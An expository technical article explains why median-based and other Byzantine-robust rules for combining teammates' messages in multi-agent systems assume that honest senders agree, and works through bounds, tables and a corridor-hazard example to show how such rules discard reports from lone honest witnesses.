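# Why median-based message aggregation presumes that honest teammates send similar messages

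## What does a median do with messages from teammates?

In a cooperative multi-agent system, agents such as robots or computer programs work towards one goal. Each agent usually sees only part of the world. A drone searching a building, for example, sees the room it is in but not the floor below. Agents therefore send one another messages, which may be numbers, vectors or text, reporting what they have observed. The receiver combines these messages with its own observations and then acts. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error to collect reward, the standard model of this situation is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. It has one environment, one reward for the whole team, and a separate, incomplete view for each agent.

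Messages help only if the receiver can rely on them, but a sensor may break or an attacker may take over a teammate's radio link. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) describe such an attack in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*. The agents learn to cooperate in a safe simulation, and then in the real world an attacker rewrites some of the messages that reach one agent. The attacker may write anything, the forgeries have the same form as genuine messages, and the receiver does not know which are forged. The only limit on the attacker is that it controls fewer than half of the messages.

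Technical papers call a sender "Byzantine", or compromised, if its messages may be arbitrary because of a fault or malice. Below, n is the number of senders, f is the most that may be compromised, and h = n − f is the number of honest ones. A robust aggregator combines n messages in a way that prevents f compromised senders from pushing the output arbitrarily far.

Suppose five teammates report how dangerous a corridor is, where 0 means clear and higher numbers mean worse hazards. The receiver gets 0, 0, 0, 0 and 9, and has to decide whether to go in.

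### The rules

The obvious thing to do is to average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

In the corridor this gives 1.8. Many learned systems combine messages in this way. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) divides existing methods into those that value all messages equally, by averaging or summing them, and those that favor some messages over others, by pruning or attention. Attention computes a weight for each message from how well it matches what the receiver currently needs. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026) reports that attention beat the mean throughout in the hardest of three simulated StarCraft scenarios, but in the other two the mean did about as well once agents had relayed messages over enough steps.

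But one liar can set the mean to any value. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for any weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights. The liar subtracts what it expects the others to contribute from its target, then divides the remainder by its own weight. To make the corridor's average 5 when it expects four zeros, it sends 25. Attention may not fix this. In TarMAC, a well-known attention scheme described in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each message carries both its content and the key from which the receiver computes its weight, so a compromised sender chooses both.

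The coordinate-wise median replaces the average with the middle value. For single numbers the receiver sorts the messages and takes the one in the middle; for vectors it does this separately for each entry k, as Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, define it:

$$[\mathrm{med}(x_1,\dots,x_n)]_k = \mathrm{median}\big([x_1]_k,\dots,[x_n]_k\big)$$

The corridor's median is 0, and it would still be 0 if the last message were nine million. In general, the median of single numbers stays between the lowest and highest honest values as long as fewer than half of the senders are compromised.

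The trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages what remains. With $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ for the sorted values of one coordinate, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, write it as

$$\mathrm{TM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j)}$$

With f = 1, the receiver throws out the 9 and one of the zeros, then averages the remaining three zeros to get 0.

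The geometric median treats each message as a point in space and looks for the location with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mathrm{GM}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \arg\min_{y}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y-x_i\rVert$$

For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so here it is 0 again. It minimizes the sum of distances to the messages, and every message pulls on it with the same strength, however extreme the message is. The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances instead, so a message pulls on it harder the further away it lies.

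Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks one of the received messages instead of computing a new value. It scores each message by its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and outputs the message with the lowest score:

$$\mathrm{Krum}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = x_{i^*},\qquad i^* = \arg\min_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

where N(i) is the set of those neighbours. The guarantee that Blanchard and colleagues prove needs n > 2f + 2, which five senders and one liar just satisfy. Each message then has two neighbours; a zero scores 0, the 9 scores 81 + 81 = 162, and the output is 0. Restricting the score to near neighbours is a precaution against collusion. If all distances counted, one liar could send an absurd value that drags the centre of the whole set away, and an accomplice could send exactly that centre and win.

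The receiver can also take a vote, as in Sun and colleagues' Ablated Message Ensemble. It works out an action from every subset of k messages, then takes the majority action, or the median if actions are numbers. With five messages and k = 2, six of the ten pairs leave out the 9.

### Two readings of the 9

All of these rules except the mean treat the corridor as clear, but the five numbers alone can't establish whether it is. If all five teammates can see the corridor and the fifth is compromised, the median's answer of 0 is correct. But the fifth may be honest and the only one who can see the corridor, while the others report 0 because nothing in their own view is dangerous. Then the hazard is 9, and the median has discarded the one report the receiver needed. The mean is wrong in both cases, though in the second it keeps a trace of the warning.

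A witness is an honest sender that can observe a given fact, and redundancy is the number of senders, honest or not, that can observe it. If all five senders can see the corridor, redundancy is five, but if only the fifth can, redundancy is one and that sender, if honest, is a lone witness.

The zeros are ambiguous too, since a 0 may mean "I looked and it is clear" or "I have nothing to report", and common engineering practice does not distinguish the two. In the experiments of *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance*, the two architectures that expect a message from every other agent receive a vector of zeros whenever a message is missing. Blanchard and colleagues let their server substitute zeros in the same way when a machine sends nothing. Such zeros dilute the real reports in a mean, but in a median, three zeros among five messages make the result 0 whatever the other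 two contain.

Something similar may happen when language models talk to each other. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) found that teams diluted the view of their most expert member and were also harmed little by a planted saboteur, and it hypothesizes that one mechanism causes both.

### Why honest messages differ

Honest agents observe different things and so send different messages, a condition called observation heterogeneity. The honest spread is how far apart these messages lie. The differences have several sources, not all of which have the same implications for the receiver.

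The simplest reason honest messages differ is location, since agents in different rooms see different things. *QMNet* (2023) has agents weight one another's messages by learned queries because a message's importance varies with its sender's position and target, which makes equal weighting hard to justify. Making honest messages like these more accurate would not make them more similar, because they concern different facts.

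Sensors are a different case. When a thermal camera and an ordinary camera point at the same smoke-filled corridor, only the thermal camera detects the fire behind the smoke. Two thermometers of the same make will also disagree by a fraction of a degree, but that is noise, which averaging and medians handle well.

Agents with different roles attend to different parts of what they see. For example, a scout reports where the opponents are, while a medic reports who is hurt. The survey of learned communication similarly describes messages as encoding the sender's own understanding of its learning or its environment, so a receiver may have reason to value some messages above others.

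Separately trained encoders are the least visible source of differences between honest messages. An encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an observation into the vector the agent sends. When two encoders are trained separately, nothing forces them to use the same entry of the vector for the same thing. Entry 7 might stand for distance in one agent's messages and temperature in another's. The two agents could look at the same corridor, agree about it and still send vectors that lie far apart. A coordinate-wise median would then compare distances with temperatures. The remedy for this kind of spread is a common code, which has little to do with trust.

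### One shared quantity, or different facts to pool

Aggregation can mean two different jobs. One is to estimate a quantity that every sender has measured. Suppose five thermometers in one room read 19, 20, 20, 21 and 95. The mean is 35 and the median is 20, so the median is clearly the better estimate. It hardly matters which honest reading the median discards, since the others carry nearly the same information. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the ideal form of this case for the trimmed mean, where all honest inputs are the same vector. Every value left after trimming then equals that vector, and so does the output.

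The other job is to pool facts that different senders hold. *Efficient Communication via Self-supervised Information Aggregation* (2023) presents a method for learning what to extract from teammates' messages, with the aim of producing a combined message that reflects the true state of the world. No single sender knows that state, so the combined message has to contain more information than any one sender's message.

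Suppose the building has five corridors, each with a hazard of 9 and one honest teammate stationed at it. Each message is then a vector with a 9 for the sender's own corridor and zeros for the four it cannot see. The receiver gets one 9 and four zeros for each corridor, so the coordinate-wise median is 0 everywhere and all five corridors appear clear. The trimmed mean with f = 1 gives the same result. The mean and the geometric median both give 1.8 for every corridor. All the messages are equally far apart, so Krum selects the one from the sender with the lowest number, which is correct for one corridor and shows the other four as clear. In *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues point out a similar weakness in the medoid, a relative of Krum that outputs the received point with the smallest total distance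 to the rest. When all the points lie at the edge of the cloud, the chosen point is at the edge too.

Taking the largest value in each coordinate would get all five corridors right, but it would also let one compromised teammate close any corridor by sending a large number. Yin and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a server that always outputs zero. No attacker can influence this server, but it is useless. A defence should therefore also be measured on its clean performance, meaning how well the team does with the defence on and no attacker. With one honest witness per corridor, the median's clean performance is the same as that server's.

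### Where the rules came from

Statisticians knew that the median and the trimmed mean protect against outliers long before anyone applied them to agents. Yin and colleagues call estimation in the presence of outliers a classical topic and cite Peter Huber's work. In that tradition, an outlier is a bad measurement of the quantity being estimated.

Engineers also developed similar rules for fault-tolerant systems. The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, by LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, describes an early algorithm for agreeing on a number, in which each node discards the F largest and F smallest values it receives and averages a selection of the rest. The paper extends the idea to networks in which nodes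 hear only their neighbours. Its correctness condition is that the agreed value must lie within the range of the honest nodes' starting values. The paper describes this condition as reasonable where any value in that range would be acceptable, as in a network of sensors whose correct readings are close together. If the fifth teammate in the corridor is a lone witness, the honest values run from 0 to 9, so an output of 0 meets the condition, as does any other number up to 9.

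Distributed machine learning took up the same tools about five years later. Many machines train one model together, each on its own share of the data, and each sends a server a gradient, the vector that indicates how to adjust the model's parameters. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum for combining gradients, and Yin and colleagues analysed the median and the trimmed mean. Both analyses assume that the honest machines resemble one another. The work on Krum assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution around the true gradient, and Yin and colleagues assume that every data point on every machine comes from one distribution. Federated learning, in which the machines are people's phones or separate institutions, rarely meets these conditions. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, found that most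 defences up to then assumed such similarity, and they called the assumption very unrealistic. The abstract of the published Krum paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists biases in local datasets among the causes of failure, along with software bugs and attackers, so an honest machine with unusual data counts as a fault to mask.

The rules entered multi-agent reinforcement learning mainly through training. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) trace the trimmed mean through several papers from 2020 and 2021 in which agents exchange estimates while they learn and discard the H highest and H lowest values from their neighbours. In their own method, agents exchange parameter vectors that describe what each has learned about the team's average reward and future returns. Each agent receives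 a private reward, but all see the complete state of the environment, so none can see a part of it that is hidden from the others.

*Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (October 2026) still assumes a common target. Its server repeatedly combines one number from each agent, an estimate of how good a given action is in a given situation. A trimming rule protects the server against a corrupted fraction of the agents. The accompanying lemma requires honest agents' numbers to have the same mean, though some may be noisier than others.

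Sun and colleagues deal with messages at the moment of action, which is closer to the corridor case. They base their voting scheme on the premise that honest messages usually contain overlapping information, which may suggest similar decisions. Five teammates looking down one corridor would satisfy that premise. Teammates spread through a building to cover more ground send messages that overlap less, and the overlap shrinks as their coverage improves.

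## Why does the median's guarantee weaken as honest messages spread out?

The median's guarantee rests on a count of senders. Take an odd number of them, n = 2m + 1, of whom f are compromised, with f no larger than m. Sort the h = n − f honest values from smallest to largest and call them $y_{(1)} \le \dots \le y_{(h)}$. Whatever the compromised teammates send, the median of all n messages satisfies

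$$y_{(m+1-f)} \;\le\; \mathrm{med}(x_1,\dots,x_n) \;\le\; y_{(m+1)}$$

The median is the (m + 1)-th smallest message, so at least m + 1 messages lie at or below it. At most f of those come from compromised senders, so at least m + 1 − f are honest, and the median cannot be smaller than the (m + 1 − f)-th smallest honest value. Similarly, at least m + 1 − f honest values lie at or above the median, so it cannot be larger than the (m + 1 − f)-th largest honest value. Since there are 2m + 1 − f honest values in all, that value is also the (m + 1)-th smallest.

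Neither limit can be tightened. If all f compromised senders report hugely negative numbers, the median lands exactly on the lower limit, and hugely positive numbers put it on the upper one. The limits are f places apart in the sorted list of honest values, with the honest median halfway between them, so an attacker can shift the result by up to f/2 places either way.

This guarantee limits the median's rank among the honest values, but the receiver cares about how far the median can move. Suppose nine teammates measure the same hazard and two of them are compromised. The median must then lie between the third and fifth smallest honest values. If the seven honest readings are 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4, 4.5 and 4.6, it must fall between 4.2 and 4.4, so the attacker can barely change it.

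### Nine senders and a bend in the corridor

The corridor now has a bend. Four honest teammates stand before it and report 0, while three stand past it, in front of a fire, and report 10. Two other teammates are compromised. The median still lies between the third and fifth smallest honest values, but these are now 0 and 10, the ends of the honest range. The honest average is 30/7, or about 4.29.

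| The two compromised senders report | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (f = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 3.33 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 and 10 | 5.56 | 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 225.56 | 10 | 6 |

In the first two rows the median moves across the whole range, while the mean moves by 2.22 and stays within 1.3 of the honest average. To cause this, the attacker only has to copy messages that several honest teammates sent, which an attack called mimic does on purpose. The mean is still no safer, since two extreme numbers raise it to 225.56 in the last row while the median stays at 10. The trimmed mean does reasonably well in all three rows because the five messages it averages, out of nine, include some from each side of the bend.

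The attacker could steer the median here because the honest teammates were split four to three. If six had reported 0 and one had reported 10, the third and fifth smallest honest values would both be 0, so two compromised senders could not change the median whatever they sent. But the median would also be 0 despite the one honest report of the fire.

### Error measured against the honest spread

The interval between two honest values is exact but awkward to use, since its width depends on which values happen to lie near the middle. Allouah and colleagues, in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a single number that allows a comparison between rules. An aggregator F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and for every set S of n − f of them,

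$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of the vectors in S. The left side is the squared distance between the rule's output and that average, and the right side is κ times the variance within S. The inequality must hold for every S because the receiver does not know which n − f senders are honest. A smaller κ gives a tighter bound. If all honest messages are identical, their variance is zero and the output must equal them, whatever the others send. The mean has no finite κ, since a single liar can move it even when the honest variance is zero.

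The condition applies to any vectors, so it covers messages between teammates as well as the gradients that Allouah and colleagues had in mind. However, its target is the average of the honest messages. Past a bend in a corridor, where the hazard is 10 and the honest average is 4.29, a rule with an excellent κ could still give the receiver a misleading number.

For the median, Allouah and colleagues prove

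$$\kappa_{\mathrm{med}} = 4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$$

which is 7.84 for nine senders and two compromised. The argument uses the fact that the median of single numbers minimises the total distance to all messages. Let e be the distance from the median to the honest average, and let $d_i$ be the distance from honest message i to that average. Moving from the honest average to the median brings the point closer to each of the f compromised messages by at most e. It also takes the point further from honest message i by at least $e - 2d_i$. The total distance therefore changes by at least $(n-2f)e - 2\sum d_i$. Since the median has the smallest total distance, this change cannot be positive, and so

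$$e \;\le\; \frac{2}{n-2f}\sum_{i} d_i$$

The average of the $d_i$ is at most the honest standard deviation s, so e is at most 2s(n − f)/(n − 2f), and squaring this bound gives κ. For vectors, the same reasoning applies to each entry, and the bound does not get worse as the vector gets longer. Earlier analyses of the coordinate-wise median had a coefficient that grew with either the number of senders or the number of entries, which made them nearly useless for long messages.

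With nine senders, two of them compromised, the median lies within 2.8 honest standard deviations of the honest average. For the seven similar readings, s is 0.2, so the error is at most 0.56. For the teammates around the bend, s is 4.95, so the error is at most 13.9, which allows any answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The rule, the number of senders and κ are the same in both cases, so the guarantee weakens only because the honest messages are more spread out.

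The constant is also loose. The worst error in the corridor table is 5.71, or about 1.15 standard deviations, so the true κ for nine senders, two of them compromised, is between 1.33 and 7.84. The dependence on spread is not an artefact of the proof, though, because the median does move by 10 when the honest values are 10 apart.

No rule can escape this dependence altogether. *Fixing by Mixing* proves that every (f, κ)-robust aggregator has

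$$\kappa \;\ge\; \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

or 0.4 for nine senders and two compromised. Let seven of the nine messages be 0 and two be 1. Perhaps the seven zeros are the honest ones. Their variance is then zero, so a robust rule must output 0. But perhaps the honest senders are the two ones and five of the zeros. Their average is 2/7 and their variance 10/49, and the output of 0 has a squared error of 4/49, which is 0.4 times the variance. The messages are the same in both cases, so the rule has to give the same answer. A rule that attained this bound would still have a guaranteed error of up to 3.1 around the bend.

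### Why the median errs when nobody attacks

Fewer potential liars should mean less error, and the universal lower bound does go to zero as f does. The median's κ, however, goes to 4.

| | Formula for κ | n = 9, f = 2 | n = 1,001, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, geometric median | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 7.84 | 4.01 |
| Krum (slightly adapted) | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 8.40 | 6.01 |
| Trimmed mean | (6f/(n − 2f))(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 3.36 | 0.006 |
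| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.40 | 0.001 |

A better proof could lower the 4 but could not bring it near zero. Suppose 500 honest teammates send −1, another 500 send +1, and one compromised sender adds another +1. The honest average is 0 and the honest variance is 1. The median, the geometric median and Krum all output +1, because 501 of the 1,001 messages are +1. The squared error is 1, equal to the honest variance, so κ is at least 1, a thousand times the universal bound. Allouah and colleagues show that κ is at least 1/3 for these three rules, for every n and every f ≥ 1.

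The compromised sender hardly matters in this example. If 1,001 honest teammates send −1 or +1, the median is whichever value has the majority, even when the average is close to 0. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) use this case in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* to show that what they call "middle-seekers" go wrong even without compromised senders. The seven honest teammates around the bend are a smaller example. Without the two compromised senders, their median is 0 and their average is 4.29.

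The formula for κ combines two sources of error. The first is that compromised senders can shift the median by f/2 places in the honest list, and this error vanishes as f goes to zero. The second is the distance between the honest median and the honest average, which does not depend on the attackers. This distance can be as large as one standard deviation, and it is close to that when the honest messages are split evenly between two values.

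The median can also miss the mean when the values don't form two clusters. *Learning from History* considers a smooth distribution with one peak and a long tail, with density $3x^{-4}$ for x of at least 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its median is about 1.26, and collecting more samples only brings the sample median closer to 1.26. The paper also proves that on some simple training problems, ordinary averaging converges to the best model while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not, for any number of machines and with none compromised. In that result every machine draws data from the same distribution, and the skewed noise in the gradients is enough to cause the failure.

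Karimireddy and colleagues, in their paper on bucketing, measured the damage when machines hold different data. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 20 machines with no attacker, making each successive digit rarer than the one before and giving the machines different parts of the data. Averaging the gradients reached 98.75% accuracy, Krum 89.90%, the geometric median 82.60% and the coordinate-wise median 80.36%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits. The coordinate-wise median reached 97.72% when the data was spread evenly over the machines, so the rule was adequate when the honest gradients were similar. These results are for gradients, where bias does its harm over many training steps, whereas a receiver may use a message only once. But the bias arises when the gradients are combined, and messages are combined in the same way.

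Such rules became popular anyway partly for historical reasons. According to *Learning from History*, classical robust statistics mainly aimed to keep the output bounded even when a large fraction of the data was bad, and the median is excellent by that standard. The field did not prioritise how close the output came to the average.

As f goes to zero, the trimmed mean becomes the ordinary mean and its κ also goes to zero. The median, by contrast, discards everything except the middle no matter how few senders are compromised. With the trimmed mean, however, the receiver must choose f in advance. A receiver guarding against two compromised senders trims four of nine messages, even when all nine are honest.

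### The error that no rule removes

Karimireddy and colleagues set a standard that captures the hoped-for behaviour. Let δ be the fraction of senders that are compromised and let ρ² bound the expected squared distance between any two honest messages. (This is a measure of honest spread, and on average it is twice the variance.) A good aggregator should then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - \bar{x} \rVert^2 \;\le\; c\,\delta\rho^2$$

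for some constant c, where $\hat{x}$ is the output and $\bar{x}$ the honest average. The error disappears if there are no compromised senders or if all honest messages agree. In the language of κ, this corresponds to a κ of order f/n.

The median, the geometric median and Krum do not meet this standard because their error is of order ρ², with no factor of δ. They meet it, or nearly meet it, if bucketing or nearest-neighbour mixing first averages messages with one another. The trimmed mean meets it without this step as long as f stays well below half.

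The typical error is proportional to ρ√δ, so for a fixed bound on the error, the number of senders that can be compromised is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between honest messages. For example, if a team spreads out over a building and its members' reports end up twice as far apart, only a quarter as many of its radios can be compromised for the same bound.

For training, Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order. If ζ² is the largest variance of the honest machines' gradients, then for any training algorithm there are problems on which the squared length of the final gradient, which would be zero at the best model, is at least of order δζ². This is because, as with the 9 in the corridor, the server cannot tell an attacker's update from that of an honest machine with unusual data. More computing time does not help, because the bound does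 not depend on the number of gradients computed.

They identify a way around this problem for large models, which can often fit every machine's data at once. When a model does, all the honest gradients shrink to zero as training approaches the optimum, so they differ less and any remaining attack stands out. Training can then reach the exact optimum, provided that the spread is not too large relative to the average gradient. It is hard to see an equivalent for messages about the world, because teammates in different rooms do not start seeing the same thing as they spend longer on the job.

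### When fewer than half is still too many

So far, the compromised fraction has only had to stay below one half, and spread has affected the size of the error. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that spread can also lower the breakdown point, the compromised fraction at which every guarantee fails.

Their starting point is that earlier theory assumed a fixed cap on the variance of honest gradients, and that this assumption fails even for fitting a straight line. Take two honest machines with one data point each, and a model with a single parameter θ. One machine's point gives a gradient of θ and the other's gives 0. The variance between them is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from its best value. They therefore let the spread grow with the signal. With $g_i$ for the gradient of honest machine i and g for the honest average, the assumption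 is

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i} \lVert g_i - g \rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2 \lVert g \rVert^2$$

G measures the disagreement that remains even at the best model, where the average gradient is zero. B measures how fast disagreement grows as the average gradient gets longer. Under this assumption, they prove, no algorithm can offer any guarantee unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

With B = 0 this is the familiar one half. With B² = 1 it is a third, with B² = 2 a quarter, and with B² = 8 a tenth. Below the limit, the loss of the trained model still exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

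$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

where μ measures how sharply the loss curves. The denominator reaches zero exactly at the breakdown point, so the unavoidable error explodes as the compromised fraction approaches it.

The 2 + B² follows fairly easily from the definition of κ. An (f, κ)-robust rule has a squared error of at most κ(G² + B²‖g‖²). If κB² is 1 or more, the permitted error is at least as long as the gradient g, and the model may step in no useful direction. Training works if κB² is below 1. Substituting the best possible κ, f/(n − 2f), and rearranging gives f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The harder part of the paper is the proof that no other method can do better. It uses two scenarios with the same loss functions but different honest machines. Past the breakdown point, the best models for the two scenarios can be arbitrarily far apart, so any single answer is arbitrarily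 bad in one of them.

The same algebra applies to a single round of messages. Suppose w of the h honest teammates report a hazard of the same size and the rest report 0. The variance of their messages divided by the square of their average is (h − w)/w, which takes the place of B², with G equal to zero. The condition then simplifies to f < w. Even an ideal rule can guarantee an error smaller than the honest average only if there are more witnesses than compromised senders. The corridor example satisfies this, with three witnesses and two compromised senders. With only one witness, the condition allows no compromised senders. The median does worse than an ideal rule. In the first row of the corridor table, it outputs 0 despite the three witnesses, so its error is the entire honest average.

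Experiments on gradients broadly agree with the theory. *Robust Distributed Learning* reports a test with ten honest machines, each holding images of handwritten digits from a single class, and between one and nine compromised machines that sent their gradients with the sign reversed. The coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum, each applied after nearest-neighbour mixing, failed consistently once more than a quarter of the machines were compromised. The test used a small linear model and one attack, and B is difficult to determine in practice, so a quarter should not be treated as a general limit. In another test, seven honest machines held one data point each and three machines were compromised. A trimmed mean with mixing still trained a usable linear model under four different attacks, although more slowly. Strong heterogeneity lowers the limit by an amount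 that depends on the problem, so training may fail on one task with 30% of machines compromised but succeed on another.

### The price in extra measurements

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) splits the final error into a part that shrinks as machines compute more gradients and a part that does not. The permanent part, measured as the length of the final gradient, is at least of order √κ · ζ. This refines the earlier lower bound of √δ · ζ by including the quality of the aggregator, which κ measures. If a rule's κ stays at 4 when almost no machines are compromised, its permanent error is still at least of order ζ.

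For the shrinking part they count how many times the honest machines must compute gradients to bring it below a tolerance ε. Let σ² be the noise in each machine's gradient that comes from sampling its data. For well-behaved (strongly convex) problems the count is at least of order

$$\frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{h\,\epsilon^2}$$

plus a term that depends on the shape of the problem. The second fraction is what averaging would cost, and it falls as honest machines join. The first does not contain the number of machines at all. With plain averaging, independent errors cancel, so a hundred honest senders give a much better estimate than ten. A robust rule's error bound depends on the spread among honest messages, and adding more honest senders does not reduce that spread. For a receiver this means that recruiting more teammates may reduce the share that an attacker controls,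 but will not by itself make the worst-case error from honest disagreement go away.

Shi and colleagues also construct training methods that match these bounds up to logarithmic factors when the loss may have many valleys. For strongly convex problems, their upper bounds carry extra powers of the condition number, a measure of how unevenly the loss curves in different directions, so a gap remains between the upper and lower bounds. The lower bounds hold for the worst aggregator with a given κ, so a particular rule can do better on a particular pattern of honest disagreement, as the trimmed mean does around the bend.

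## What is lost when only a few honest teammates can see something?

The bounds above limit how far a rule's output can be from the honest average. But for a receiver about to enter a corridor, it matters more whether a report from the one or two teammates who have seen a fire changes the output at all.

Suppose a receiver that guards against two compromised teammates gets two 10s and seven 0s. As with the lone 9 in the corridor, the 10s may come from liars or from the only teammates who can see a fire. A rule that uses only the numbers gives the same output in both cases, so a rule that stops two liars from raising a false alarm also stops two honest witnesses from raising a real one.

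More generally, suppose that changing any f of the n messages moves the output of a rule F by at most ε. Let x be the messages the receiver would get if nobody had seen the fire, and x′ the messages it gets when w witnesses report it. The two lists differ in w places, so whenever w ≤ f,

$$\lVert F(x') - F(x)\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Median-based aggregation limits the influence of f honest teammates who alone can see something, just as it limits the influence of f attackers. This limit applies even if all nine teammates are honest, because f is the number of compromised teammates the receiver prepares for, whether or not there are any.

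In the fire example, ε is zero for any rule with a finite κ, because seven of the nine messages are identical and the output must equal that shared message.

A robust rule can respond once there are more than f witnesses, but some rules need more witnesses than others. The table shows the output when some of nine honest teammates report 10 and the rest report 0.

| Witnesses | Mean | Trimmed mean (f = 2) | Median | Centred clipping (v = 0, τ = 3) |
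|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 5.56 | 6 | 10 | 1.67 |

The trimmed mean loses only the reports it must lose to protect against two liars. The median also loses the reports of three or four witnesses. A receiver that uses the median but expects at most two compromised teammates therefore loses as many reports as it would need to lose to guard against four.

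The last column is a rule that Karimireddy and colleagues tested on gradients. Centred clipping starts from a guess v, pulls any message further than τ from the guess back to that distance, and then averages:

$$\mathrm{CC}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right)$$

Each message can move the output by at most τ/n from the guess, which is a third of a point here, so a liar who sends nine million has the same effect as a witness who sends 10. The rule has no finite κ, because two liars can shift the output even when the other seven messages are identical. For the same reason, two witnesses also shift the output.

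Giving a lone liar as much influence as a lone honest witness may do less harm than ignoring both. If a detour takes a minute and a fire would destroy the robot, the receiver may decide to detour whenever anyone reports a fire. A liar can then waste its time, but cannot hide a fire that an honest teammate has reported. This works as long as detours stay short, and a liar who reports a fire in every corridor can make them long. The argument for equal influence also assumes that the receiver has only the messages to go on. If it can check a report against its own observations, it may be able to treat a witness and a liar differently.

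### Deciding from pairs of messages

Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), the voting scheme of Sun and colleagues, was built for messages, and it lets us count exactly how many witnesses it takes to change a decision. The receiver's policy is a neural network that turns the receiver's own history and k messages into an action. During training, with nobody attacking, the receiver acts on k of its n messages, drawn at random at each step, and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In deployment, it runs the same policy on every subset of k messages and takes the median or the majority of the proposed actions. With ten agents and k = 2, this means 36 runs per step. A larger team can use a random sample of the subsets, but the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

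Besides the premise that honest messages overlap, the guarantee for numerical actions needs more than half of the subsets to be free of compromised senders:

$$\binom{n-f}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}$$

The left side counts the ways to choose k messages from the honest senders, and the binomial on the right counts the ways to choose k messages from all senders. Under this condition, the median proposal lies within the range of proposals based only on honest messages.

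With eight messages, two of them from compromised senders, and k = 2, there are 28 pairs, and 15 of them avoid both compromised senders. The attackers can influence the other 13, which is too few to control the median. With subsets of three, only 20 of 56 would exclude the attackers, so two is the largest subset size at which most subsets are free of attackers.

If the two attackers are instead two honest witnesses to a fire, the same 13 pairs contain a warning. In the other 15, the policy has no sign of a fire, and if it proposes the same action for all of them, the median is that action. With a third witness, 18 pairs contain a warning, and the median can follow it if one report in a pair is enough to change the policy's proposal. Three attackers could also influence 18 pairs. The next table gives these counts for other subset sizes, still with eight messages.

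| Subset size k | Number of subsets | With one given sender | With at least one of two | With at least one of three | Attackers the condition allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 28 | 7 | 13 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 56 | 21 | 36 | 46 | 1 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 55 | 65 | 0 |
| 5 | 56 | 35 | 50 | 55 | 0 |

Each sender appears in a fraction k/n of the subsets, so a lone witness can control the median only if k is more than half of n. With eight messages, k must be at least 5, and a single attacker can then control the median too. At k = 8 there is only one subset, so AME provides no defence.

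AME with pairs needs only three witnesses to reach the witnesses' value, while taking the median of the eight messages directly needs five. AME needs fewer because a witness can change the proposal of every pair it belongs to.

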